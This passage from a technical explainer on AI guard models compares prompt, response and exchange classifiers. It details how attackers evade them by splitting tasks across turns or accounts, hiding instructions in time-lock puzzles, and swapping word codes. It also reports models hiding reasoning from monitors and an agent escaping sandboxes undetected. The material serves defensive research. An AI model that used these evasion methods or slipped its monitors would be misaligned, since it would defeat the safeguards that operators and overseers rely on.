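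Two guards with similar F1 scores can also differ widely in their false positives. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on 72,229 prompts and responses from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. The paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard scored within one point of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on average. But on one measure of false positives, it flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

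A newer guard may simply be stricter than its predecessor. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) scored fifteen guards in a single run. On its robustness test for inputs, Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 8% of safe prompts and missed 38% of unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 24% and missed 16%. On prompts from Aegis 2.0, another benchmark, Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 score than Llama Guard 3 8B, 0.71 against 0.76.

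### Results on unfamiliar prompts

Guard models may have been trained on the public benchmarks or on very similar prompts. To check for this, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a research project or a corporate security review. The table shows results for five of the guards. Its error columns cover all 1,445 prompts and include unreadable verdicts as errors.

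| Guard model | Errors on harmless prompts | Errors on harmful prompts | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8.8% | 18.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8.2% | 22.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 12.0% | 22.9% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 4.1% | 67.8% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.7% | 78.2% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

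Even the best guard here makes far too many mistakes to block prompts by itself on a large service. Almost all of Young's harmless prompts are ordinary conversations. At an error rate of 8.8%, Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag about 88,000 of every million such prompts, compared with about 1,000 at the threshold Cunningham and colleagues used. Part of the difference is that Qwen3Guard covers many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary conversations touch on.

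The two accuracy columns exaggerate the drop on new prompts for some models. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, and most guards pass nearly all of those, which raises their accuracy on the public set. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful. By Young's totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B caught between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

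Some of the labels are also disputable. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access a vendor database. Young counts this as social engineering, an attempt to trick people into giving access, but many operators would want a guard to let it through. The new set is small, and Young wrote it expecting these framings to work, so it is better evidence that guards can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts than of how often they do. All the prompts were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a particular guard may do better.

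Two of the guards also failed by answering the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and an older Granite Guardian in 11.1%. Both had apparently reverted to behaving like the chat models they were built from. A user would see the answer only if the surrounding software displayed it, but either way the operator would get no verdict.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) offers an explanation for the wider problem and a better way to test for it, which is to hold back a whole dataset from training. The usual test holds back some prompts from every dataset. Using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, the paper found that classifiers scored 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC higher on the usual test. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

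A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. If one dataset contains mostly attacks and another mostly harmless chat, a detector can score well by recognising each dataset's style, which won't help with prompts from a new source. The detectors in this study were probes on activations, so the size of the drop may not carry over to guard models that read text. But the differences in style are in the text itself, so an operator choosing a guard model can check for the same problem by testing it on a dataset its developer did not use.

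## Why a harmless-looking prompt defeats a check on the prompt alone

Better training data would fix some of the misses that guard models make. Others would remain, because a prompt doesn't always contain enough information to show what answer it will lead to. The argument runs as follows:

1. To stop harmful answers by reading prompts, a classifier has to predict what the model will do with each prompt.
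2. What the model does depends on computation that the classifier doesn't perform, and sometimes on information that the classifier doesn't have.
3. The classifier can't block every prompt whose outcome is uncertain, because it has to let nearly all harmless prompts through.
4. So some prompts that pass the classifier will lead to harmful answers, and attackers can search for them.

Under the lemonade ban, a user might write, "My children want to sell a cold drink from a table outside our house. What's the traditional choice, and how do I make it?" The prompt doesn't mention lemonade, lemons or sugar, but a model that has learned about lemonade stands will probably reply with a lemonade recipe. To flag the prompt for the right reason, a classifier has to work out that the answer is lemonade, which is part of what the model does to answer. A classifier that flagged every question about cold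 drinks would catch this prompt, but it would also block people asking about iced tea.

Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains. If two users ask for a summer drink, the model might describe iced tea to one and lemonade to the other. When one possible answer is harmful and another is not, no single verdict on the prompt is right for both.

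A classifier can often tell where an exchange is going without the model's computation. For example, the words "How do I make lemonade?" are enough. The argument still holds as long as no such shortcut works for every prompt.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows how much can depend on the model rather than its input. It tests monitors on agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In one set of tests, a tool gave the agent text containing a malicious instruction, which the agent either obeyed or ignored. A monitor that read only the user's messages and the tools' output had an AUC of 51% at telling these outcomes apart, where 50% is guessing. A monitor that read the whole exchange and judged the agent's actions scored over 98%. Part of the gap comes from what each monitor had to judge. A monitor that read the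 whole exchange but judged the intent behind the tasks scored only 52%.

### How a harmful request can look harmless

The table lists four ways a harmful request can get past a prompt classifier, and what the classifier would need in order to catch each one.

| Why the prompt looks harmless | Lemonade example | What the classifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect wording | The question about a table outside the house | Enough knowledge and computation to work out the likely answer |
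| Parts spread over a prompt or conversation | One message asks about squeezing lemons, the next about sweetening the juice, the next about adding water | All the parts, read together |
| Requests that are harmful only in combination | Three accounts each ask one of those questions | The requests from the other accounts |
| Harm that depends on who is asking | Staff may have the recipe and the public may not, but both ask for it in the same words | Reliable information about the user |

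Indirectly worded prompts can defeat a defence even when they weren't adapted to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models. The prompts are fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. One of the defences tested, Erase-and-Check, deletes more and more text from the end of a prompt and flags the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. This suits attacks like GCG, which add a string that the defence can delete. On the fluent prompts, deleting more text made no difference to the attack success rate, because their harmful meaning runs through the whole text and there is no separate string to remove.

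An attacker can also spread the parts of a request across one long prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that such prompts got past their prompt classifier but often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the model had to put the parts back together.

When the parts arrive in separate turns, it matters how a monitor combines them. Pratap and colleagues tested one that scores each turn and keeps a running total:

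$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

Here $G_i$ is the total after turn $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the evidence from that turn. It is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks more ordinary. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. If every turn looks ordinary, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. This monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

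Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation can't connect requests made in separate conversations. An attacker can ask for harmless pieces in several conversations and assemble them elsewhere. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call such requests mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship*. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this attacker doesn't need to trick the model, since the model has no reason to refuse any of the requests.

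In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how well splitting works on 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as stealing data and tampering with audit records. They had a language model split each task into an average of about six requests. Three guard models, reading each request alone, classified about 97% of them as harmless. Human reviewers agreed with the guards on 95% to 99% of a sample, so the guards were mostly right about the individual requests.

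Six of the seven agents in the study refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given each task whole, and completed almost none. The team then split the same tasks into separate requests and cleared the history after each request. The six agents refused some part of only 6% to 17% of the split tasks and fully completed 43% to 68%. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the tools rather than refusals.

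When harm depends on who is asking, the prompt may contain no sign of it. A security engineer and an attacker can ask the same question about the same code. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing access control from computer security, which means deciding in advance which users and data sources to trust and limiting what the others can reach. Anthropic takes a similar approach by offering Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

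### Programs that no algorithm can classify

Two groups have proved versions of the argument. Glukhov and colleagues consider prompts that contain a program, or instructions that work like one. They apply Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 about what algorithms can determine about programs. If $\mathbb{P}$ is the set of permitted behaviours, then the set of permitted programs is

$$\{\langle M \rangle \mid L(M) \in \mathbb{P}\}$$

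where $\langle M \rangle$ is the text of a program $M$ and $L(M)$ is the set of inputs it accepts, which represents its behaviour. As long as some programs are permitted and others are not, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

A program could carry out a calculation and print a lemonade recipe only if the calculation ends. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a program prints the recipe could also determine whether any calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

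The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems. A chatbot stops after a limited number of tokens, so you can always find out what it will answer by running it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious classifier, which could avoid misses by blocking every program it can't show to be safe, but would block some harmless programs too. Antivirus software has the same trade-off, and Glukhov and colleagues cite it as evidence that judging programs is also hard in practice, especially when they're written to avoid detection.

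### Prompts that no faster filter can recognise

Since running the model would reveal the answer, the practical problem is whether a classifier can predict the answer with much less computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this isn't always possible. Their main theorem starts with any generator $G$ of innocent prompts, provided that it produces a wide enough variety. There then exist a language model and a second generator $G'$ whose prompts make that model act on a harmful instruction $m$. For every filter $F$ that runs much faster than the model,

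$$\Big|\Pr_{z \leftarrow G}[F(z)=1] - \Pr_{z \leftarrow G'(m)}[F(z)=1]\Big| \le \lambda^{-\Omega(1)}$$

Here $F(z)=1$ means the filter flags prompt $z$. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$, a measure of the strength of the cryptography, increases. The filter therefore flags innocent and harmful prompts at nearly the same rate. If it flags 0.1% of the innocent prompts, it catches only about 0.1% of the harmful ones.

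The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. An attacker hides the harmful instruction in such a puzzle and puts the puzzle in a prompt that is statistically almost the same as an innocent one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. A fast filter that could recognise these prompts would be a shortcut for breaking the puzzle, and the theorem assumes that no such shortcut exists. Cryptographers widely believe this but haven't proved it. Innocent prompts must also vary widely, because if users could send only ten different prompts, the filter could check each one against a list.

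The proof's main limitation is that it uses a model specially built to solve these puzzles, which Ball and colleagues accept may seem contrived. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't prove that any particular commercial model is vulnerable. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave evidence that some are. Their attacks, based on the same gap in computation, succeeded on four unmodified commercial chatbots.

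Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter without access to a model's internals can make the model safe. The theorem supports this if "safe" means a guarantee against every attack. It doesn't show that such filters are useless, or that a detector with access to the activations would succeed.

### Whether a more capable classifier escapes the argument

Ball and colleagues' main theorem does not cover a filter as slow and capable as the model. Such a filter could run the model on the prompt and read the trial answer, but it would then be checking a response, and the service would have to generate two answers for each prompt it let through. The second answer might also differ from the one the filter read, because of randomness in the model's choice of words.

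A filter this capable can still be useful because it only has to return a verdict. A developer can train it for that single job, and an attacker then has to get past two differently trained systems. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, because a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model, and one who didn't would have to find a way to make the filter itself safe. The stronger objection is the time it takes. When Fairoze and colleagues used a large reasoning model as a guard, it detected their attacks but took about 70 times as long as fast classifiers.

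A more capable classifier is better at recognising a harmful request that is worded indirectly or split into parts within one prompt, because the prompt contains all the information needed. But even the most capable classifier can't make up for missing information. It can't connect a request to another one sent to a different company's model, or tell an engineer from an attacker who copies the engineer's wording.

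Ball and colleagues prove that if a model cooperates with an attacker and the two share a secret key, no filter can recognise the attacker's prompts in a realistic amount of time, even a filter much more powerful than the model. The proof needs only standard assumptions about encryption. The result matters to a developer who suspects that someone has tampered with the model, or that the model is deliberately working against its safeguards.

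### How much the worst case matters

A proof that dangerous prompts exist doesn't show that they are easy to find. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has proved more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His proof extends Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems but doesn't give attackers a method for finding such prompts, according to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (June 2026). If each successful prompt took years to find, a prompt classifier would be good enough for most purposes.

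The experiments suggest that many such prompts are easy to produce. Pratap and colleagues used publicly available jailbreaks without adapting them to any defence, and a perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials. Kothamasu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than the best agents they tested, to split their tasks. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 report of an espionage campaign whose organisers had divided a cyberattack into small tasks for the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

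These attacks are less useful because disguising a request often makes the model's answer worse, and splitting one requires knowing how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker gains nothing from a mosaic prompt if they must already know the forbidden answer to ask for its pieces. In Kothamasu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o could supply the plan because the tasks combined ordinary operations on files, databases and messages. Their result is weaker evidence about chemical weapons, where a non-expert may lack both the plan and the individual steps.

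### Which limits also apply to responses

A check on the response runs after the answer is written, so it doesn't have to predict the answer from the prompt. In the lemonade-stand example, a response classifier can check the recipe itself.

Checking the response has a large advantage over checking the prompt when the forbidden content is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model revealing secrets it had been given. A filter that searched each response for the known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. A filter on the prompt would have needed to anticipate every way of asking for the secrets. But few kinds of harmful content can be reduced to a short list of exact values, and this kind of search can miss a secret that the model writes in another form.

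Glukhov and colleagues use this kind of rewriting to prove a limit on response checks. They assume that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user chooses, and that the checker doesn't know which codes the user can read. They also require the checker to treat a coded version of a forbidden answer as forbidden. Any harmless-looking answer stands for a forbidden one in some code, so the checker must allow every answer or none.

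The theorem assumes that a check must be certain, whereas a real classifier estimates probabilities. A recipe for lemon tart could be a coded recipe for lemonade, but it almost certainly isn't. The theorem also covers only checks that read the response alone. A user normally has to explain the code to the model, so an exchange classifier may read the explanation.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about responses covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even filters with more computing time than the model. It assumes that the harm is difficult to recognise in the text and that the model was built to produce such answers. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The theorem is less relevant to weapons instructions, because a good classifier can usually recognise an answer that a non-expert can follow.

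Spreading a harmful task over separate conversations defeats prompt checks and response checks equally, because each answer is as harmless as the request that led to it. Checking the response also provides no better information about who is asking.

### What prompt checks still achieve

A prompt classifier stops recognisable requests with little compute, so attackers have to disguise or divide them, which takes effort and may leave them with worse answers. Vassilev recommends making attacks harder in this way, with defenders searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails until finding the next attack takes more resources than most attackers have.

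Reading a user's messages together also catches many harmful tasks that are split into several requests. Pramod and colleagues tested this on 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests. A monitor that read the user's messages and the tools' output, but not the agent's own messages, flagged 94% of these tasks at a false positive rate of at most 10%. That limit is 100 times the false positive rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set their prompt classifier. The monitor's rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless tasks in this test were counterparts to the harmful ones. Nobody had adapted the requests to get past the monitor.

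The same monitor usually raised its first flag before the agent had done anything harmful. In at most 14% of the harmful tasks, the first flag came after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete. An early flag can prevent harm, but it may also interrupt someone whose requests are still innocent, so an operator could respond by monitoring the user more closely instead of blocking them.

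A provider can extend the check across conversations by keeping each user's recent requests and judging them together. Kothamasu and colleagues warn that an attacker can get round this by using several accounts, or by sending different parts of the task to different companies' models.

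## Checking the response, alone and with its prompt

Once a model starts to answer, a detector can look for the forbidden help itself. An attacker can vary the answer much less than the prompt, because the answer has to be useful. If lemonade recipes were forbidden, an attacker could ask for one in French, as a riddle or as a scene in a play, but any answer that a cook could follow would have to convey the lemons, the sugar and the water.

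Sharma and colleagues saw a sign of this when they tested their classifiers on jailbreak methods they had left out of the training data. Their response classifiers did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. They suggest that a new kind of prompt can still lead to a familiar kind of answer, and that many of the new methods made the model's answers worse in ways that looked suspicious.

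Judging an answer can still be harder than judging a prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* compares a prompt guard and a response guard of the same size on three benchmarks that label both prompts and responses. The response guard had the lower F1 score on all three: 96.4 against 98.7 on HarmBench, 83.5 against 87.9 on Aegis 2.0, and 71.9 against 95.9 on WildGuardTest, where it missed 30% of the harmful answers. The harmful aim is often explicit in a request, while an answer may contain one harmful paragraph among several harmless ones, and the guard has to judge whether the details are specific enough to use. But even a perfect prompt guard can't detect whether the model helped with a harmful request, because it doesn't check the answer.

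### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

A response classifier has the most evidence when it checks the whole answer, but the user then either waits for the check or reads the text before it is checked. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a version that reads finished answers and a streaming version that scores answers as the model writes them. On six benchmarks of responses, the 4-billion-parameter version that reads finished answers has an average F1 score of 83.6, and the streaming version has a slightly lower 81.0.

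The streaming classifier that Sharma and colleagues built is a language model with an extra layer. This layer turns the classifier's own activations at each token into a probability that the full answer will be harmful. It runs as follows:

1. The guarded model writes a token.
2. The classifier processes that token, reusing its saved computation on the earlier ones.
3. The extra layer produces a new score.
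4. If the score is above the threshold, the software stops the answer. Otherwise the model continues.

Each training answer has one label, harmful ($y=1$) or harmless ($y=0$), and the classifier learns to predict it from every point in the answer. The main part of the training loss adds up the errors over all $T$ tokens:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y,\, p_t)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the score $p_t$ moves away from the label. Suppose half the training answers that begin "Squeeze the juice of four lemons" are lemonade recipes and half are lemon tart recipes. At that point in the answer, a score of 0.5 gives the lowest total penalty. The score is therefore a forecast of whether the answer will be a lemonade recipe. A low enough threshold would stop the lemonade recipe before it revealed much, but it would also stop every lemon tart recipe that begins the same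 way.

Once the software has stopped an answer, it stays stopped, so a single high score in a harmless answer does as much damage as many. To prepare the classifier for this, Sharma and colleagues gradually change how they compute the score during training:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_t$ is the extra layer's raw output at token $t$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so each token's own score counts. It reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, after which only the highest score so far counts. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because each error then corrects the classifier at only one token.

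The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* learns from more detailed labels, which mark the point in each harmful training answer where the harm begins and treat the tokens before it as safe. If an answer opens with a paragraph on the history of lemonade, the guard learns not to flag it until the recipe starts. However, the developer has to find or construct that point in every harmful training answer.

Operators also have to choose how much evidence of harm is enough to stop an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops an answer after marking $k$ tokens as harmful. A higher $k$ avoids false alarms from one odd word, but it lets more text through and causes more misses. The HaloGuard rule stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. A rule that required ten high scores in a row could never stop an answer shorter than ten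 tokens.

### Delay, leaked text and repeated checks

A streaming classifier can score one token while the model writes the next, so it delays the answer only if it is slower than the model. The HaloGuard guard is small, with 0.8 billion parameters. On one H100, a data-centre chip, it takes about 24 milliseconds to score the next token in each of 64 answers at once. That is 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per token, but each verdict still takes 24 milliseconds to arrive. A model that wrote more than about 42 tokens a second would have to wait for the guard or keep writing while unscored tokens built up.

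If the software shows each token immediately, the user sees everything the model wrote before the classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues checked how often this text was already harmful. They took 10,000 answers that jailbreaks had produced, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They shortened each answer that the response classifier had blocked, ending it at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. A test on finished answers would count these as successes for the classifier. If we count them as failures, the share of attempts that may have given the attacker harmful text rises from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

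An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard stops answers in time. During development, the HaloGuard team compared two versions of its guard. One had the better F1 score, 81.0 against 76.3, but was worse at catching harm that began partway through an answer, with a recall of 47.6% against 72.6%. The team released a guard of the first kind and advises operators who can't accept any leaks on the most serious topics to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it. At 50 tokens a second, holding back 25 tokens delays the text by half a second and lets the classifier flag harm up to 25 tokens late without the user seeing it.

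Checking repeatedly also creates more chances for a false alarm. A classifier that scores every token has 600 chances to stop a harmless 600-token answer. If the errors were independent, flagging only 0.1% of such answers would require an error rate of about one in 600,000 tokens. Real scores change gradually from one token to the next, so the requirement is less strict. Still, a threshold that works for one verdict per answer may be too low for 600 verdicts.

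### The first Constitutional Classifiers study

In a study published in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, each meant to cover a weakness of the other. The response classifier could catch harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts, and the prompt classifier could block prompts that set up a code.

The prompt classifier labeled prompts by predicting the next word, as most guard models do. This method was more accurate for responses too, but the team chose the extra layer for the response classifier because it made streaming simpler.

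For the main automated evaluation, the team fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined known and new jailbreak techniques to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, and tested the system on 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. An attempt succeeded if the answer addressed the original question, covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, and included at least two harmful topics. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

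The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions from real users, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions.

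The team estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of this came from the prompt classifier, because the average prompt in their sample, including any earlier conversation and documents, was about 19,300 tokens, and the average answer was about 600. The estimate assumes that the response classifier reads each finished answer once, so it may understate the cost of checking answers as they stream.

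In a separate comparison, on a sample of prompts that human testers had written to attack the prototype, the attack success rate was about 14% with refusal training alone, 2% when a prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The response classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded with the prompt classifier. The team didn't report a result for the response classifier alone, so it's unclear which classifier was stronger.

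### Answers that look harmless without their prompt

A response classifier can recognise a harmful answer only if the harm is visible in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could get a model to disguise its answers, for example by replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones. In Anthropic's example, the model referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings".

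Under the lemonade ban, a user might tell the model to write "apple" wherever it means "lemon". The answer then begins "Squeeze the juice of four apples, stir in the sugar and top up with cold water". On its own, this looks like a slightly odd recipe for an apple drink, and nothing in the text shows that the response classifier should block it. Someone who has also read the prompt can see that the recipe is for lemonade.

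Other disguises are easier to catch, such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It is recognisable and anyone can decode it, so a response classifier can flag it without the prompt. Disguises are harder to catch when they produce ordinary-looking text whose meaning depends on the prompt.

The prompt classifier was supposed to block prompts that set up disguised answers, but attackers could get past it by scattering the pieces of a request through a long prompt. When an attack also disguised the answer, the prompt classifier and the response classifier each had only part of the evidence.

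### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both of the earlier classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt:

1. The classifier reads the prompt by itself and can block it before the model answers.
2. The model begins to answer, and the software sends its tokens to the classifier in small batches.
3. The classifier scores each batch in the context of the prompt and the answer so far.
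4. If the score passes the threshold, the software stops the answer. Otherwise the classifier waits for the next batch.

The software saves the classifier's computation on the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to reread a long prompt for every batch. Larger batches mean fewer checks, but they let the model write more text between checks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing prompt classifier worked well on exchanges, so they used it without special training.

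In the apple example, the classifier reads the instruction to swap the words before it reads the recipe. Reading the answer after the prompt also helps with requests split into pieces, because the text in which the model reassembles them tends to resemble the codes the classifier learned to block.

In human red-teaming, testers found serious jailbreaks against the exchange classifier less than half as often per attempt as against the separate classifiers. The refusal rate on real traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%. We can't attribute all of the improvement to context, because the exchange classifier was also built on a larger model than the response classifier it replaced. A fair test would compare it with a response classifier of the same size that sees the same responses without their prompts.

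The larger model also made the exchange classifier use about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. A smaller exchange classifier would use less compute but would probably be less accurate. The later production system avoids most of the extra compute by running a compute-heavy classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

A classifier that reads the prompt along with the response may judge the prompt and ignore the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* tested for this with 332 prompts, each paired with a safe response and one that turned harmful partway through. The paper's guard, which reads both prompt and response, initially got only 13.9% of the pairs right, flagging the harmful response and not the safe one. It flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, which it would sometimes have done if it had been reading the responses and making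 ordinary mistakes. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

This is because almost 98% of the harmful answers in the first round of training were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well by recognising prompts that tend to get harmful answers. The team then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers. Each harmful answer was matched with a safe one, and about half the harmful ones started harmlessly. Averaging the copy with the original cut false positives on the six benchmarks by 38% and raised the F1 score from 72.8 to 83.6.

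The improved guard still flagged 14.3% of safe answers and missed 19.5% of harmful ones. Some of those errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmarks, which the team found caused about a fifth of an earlier version's apparent mistakes. The rates are still far too high for a guard that blocks answers on a large service by itself. Anyone choosing an exchange classifier can easily repeat the paired test by giving the classifier the same lemonade question once with a refusal and once with a recipe.

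### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising an answer makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect by giving Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, with and without two jailbreak methods. Both methods break up the request and disguise the answer. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Condition | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond | Chance of getting ten steps right at that accuracy |
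|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 74.2% | about 5% |
| More damaging method | 32.3% | about 0.001% |
| Less damaging method | 49% | about 0.08% |

The more damaging method left the model only a little better than guessing, while the other left it with about half its advantage over guessing. The loss therefore seems to depend on the method, and attackers who keep searching may find one that does very little damage. If every method were as damaging as the first, developers could rely on the loss as a kind of protection.

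Small differences in accuracy also compound over a long process. The last column shows the chance of getting ten steps in a row right if the model were as likely to get each step right as an exam question. By this rough calculation, the less damaging method is about 65 times as useful as the other. The true ratio could be very different, because real steps aren't independent exam questions and people can recover from some mistakes by asking again.

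Neither method used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so these figures don't show how much the "food flavorings" trick degrades the model's answers. Swapping a few words might degrade them less than the tested methods did, because the model can work out an ordinary answer and change only the names. That would make the trick more attractive to attackers. Reading the prompt also helps most against this kind of disguise.

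### Whether written reasoning counts as part of the response

If users can see a model's written reasoning, a detector should check it like the rest of the response, since a lemonade recipe in the reasoning is as useful as one in the answer. If users can't see it, a recipe there does no harm by itself, but it is evidence about what the answer means. For example, a model that has to write "apple" for "lemon" may first work out the recipe in plain words.

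OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more when they could read the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it, and a response classifier trained only on finished answers could mistake that discussion for help. The HaloGuard team left reasoning out because of this risk, and says that covering it would require training data that includes reasoning.

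Hidden reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in AISI's tests to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

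A jailbreak prompt could include such an instruction, so a detector shouldn't treat clean reasoning as a sign that the answer is harmless. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. For now, it is safest to use hidden reasoning only as an extra reason to flag an exchange.

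### What an agent's response includes

An agent's final message may reveal very little about what it did. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a lemonade recipe to a friend. The agent writes the recipe into its email tool, sends it and replies "Done". A detector that reads only the reply would miss any harmful text in the email, because that text is in the tool call, the instruction that the agent sends to the tool. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, count an agent's tool calls as well as its outputs among the actions that a monitor can review.

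The timing of the check also changes for tool calls. Stopping a chat answer halfway limits how much the user learns, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The software should therefore hold each tool call until the detector has checked all of it. This delay disrupts the user less than holding back a chat answer, since the user usually isn't reading the call as the agent writes it.

Guards trained on chat may not be suitable for checking agents. HaloGuard covers tool calls only where they appear as text in the response, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well it would classify an agent's commands. An exchange classifier for agents also needs the results that tools return as input, since these can contain malicious instructions.

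Reading every action may still not be enough. AISI had agents try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, and the 45% excludes those runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so the ones it missed were mostly those that took only a few simple commands.

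An agent's tool calls, like a user's requests, can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. For example, an agent could save the ingredients in one file and the quantities in another, then print both. The detector therefore has to check each new call together with the user's request and the earlier calls.

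## Reading the model's internal state with probes

A text classifier has to interpret an exchange from the words alone, even though the guarded model has already processed the same words to produce its answer. A probe reuses that processing, so it takes little compute to run.

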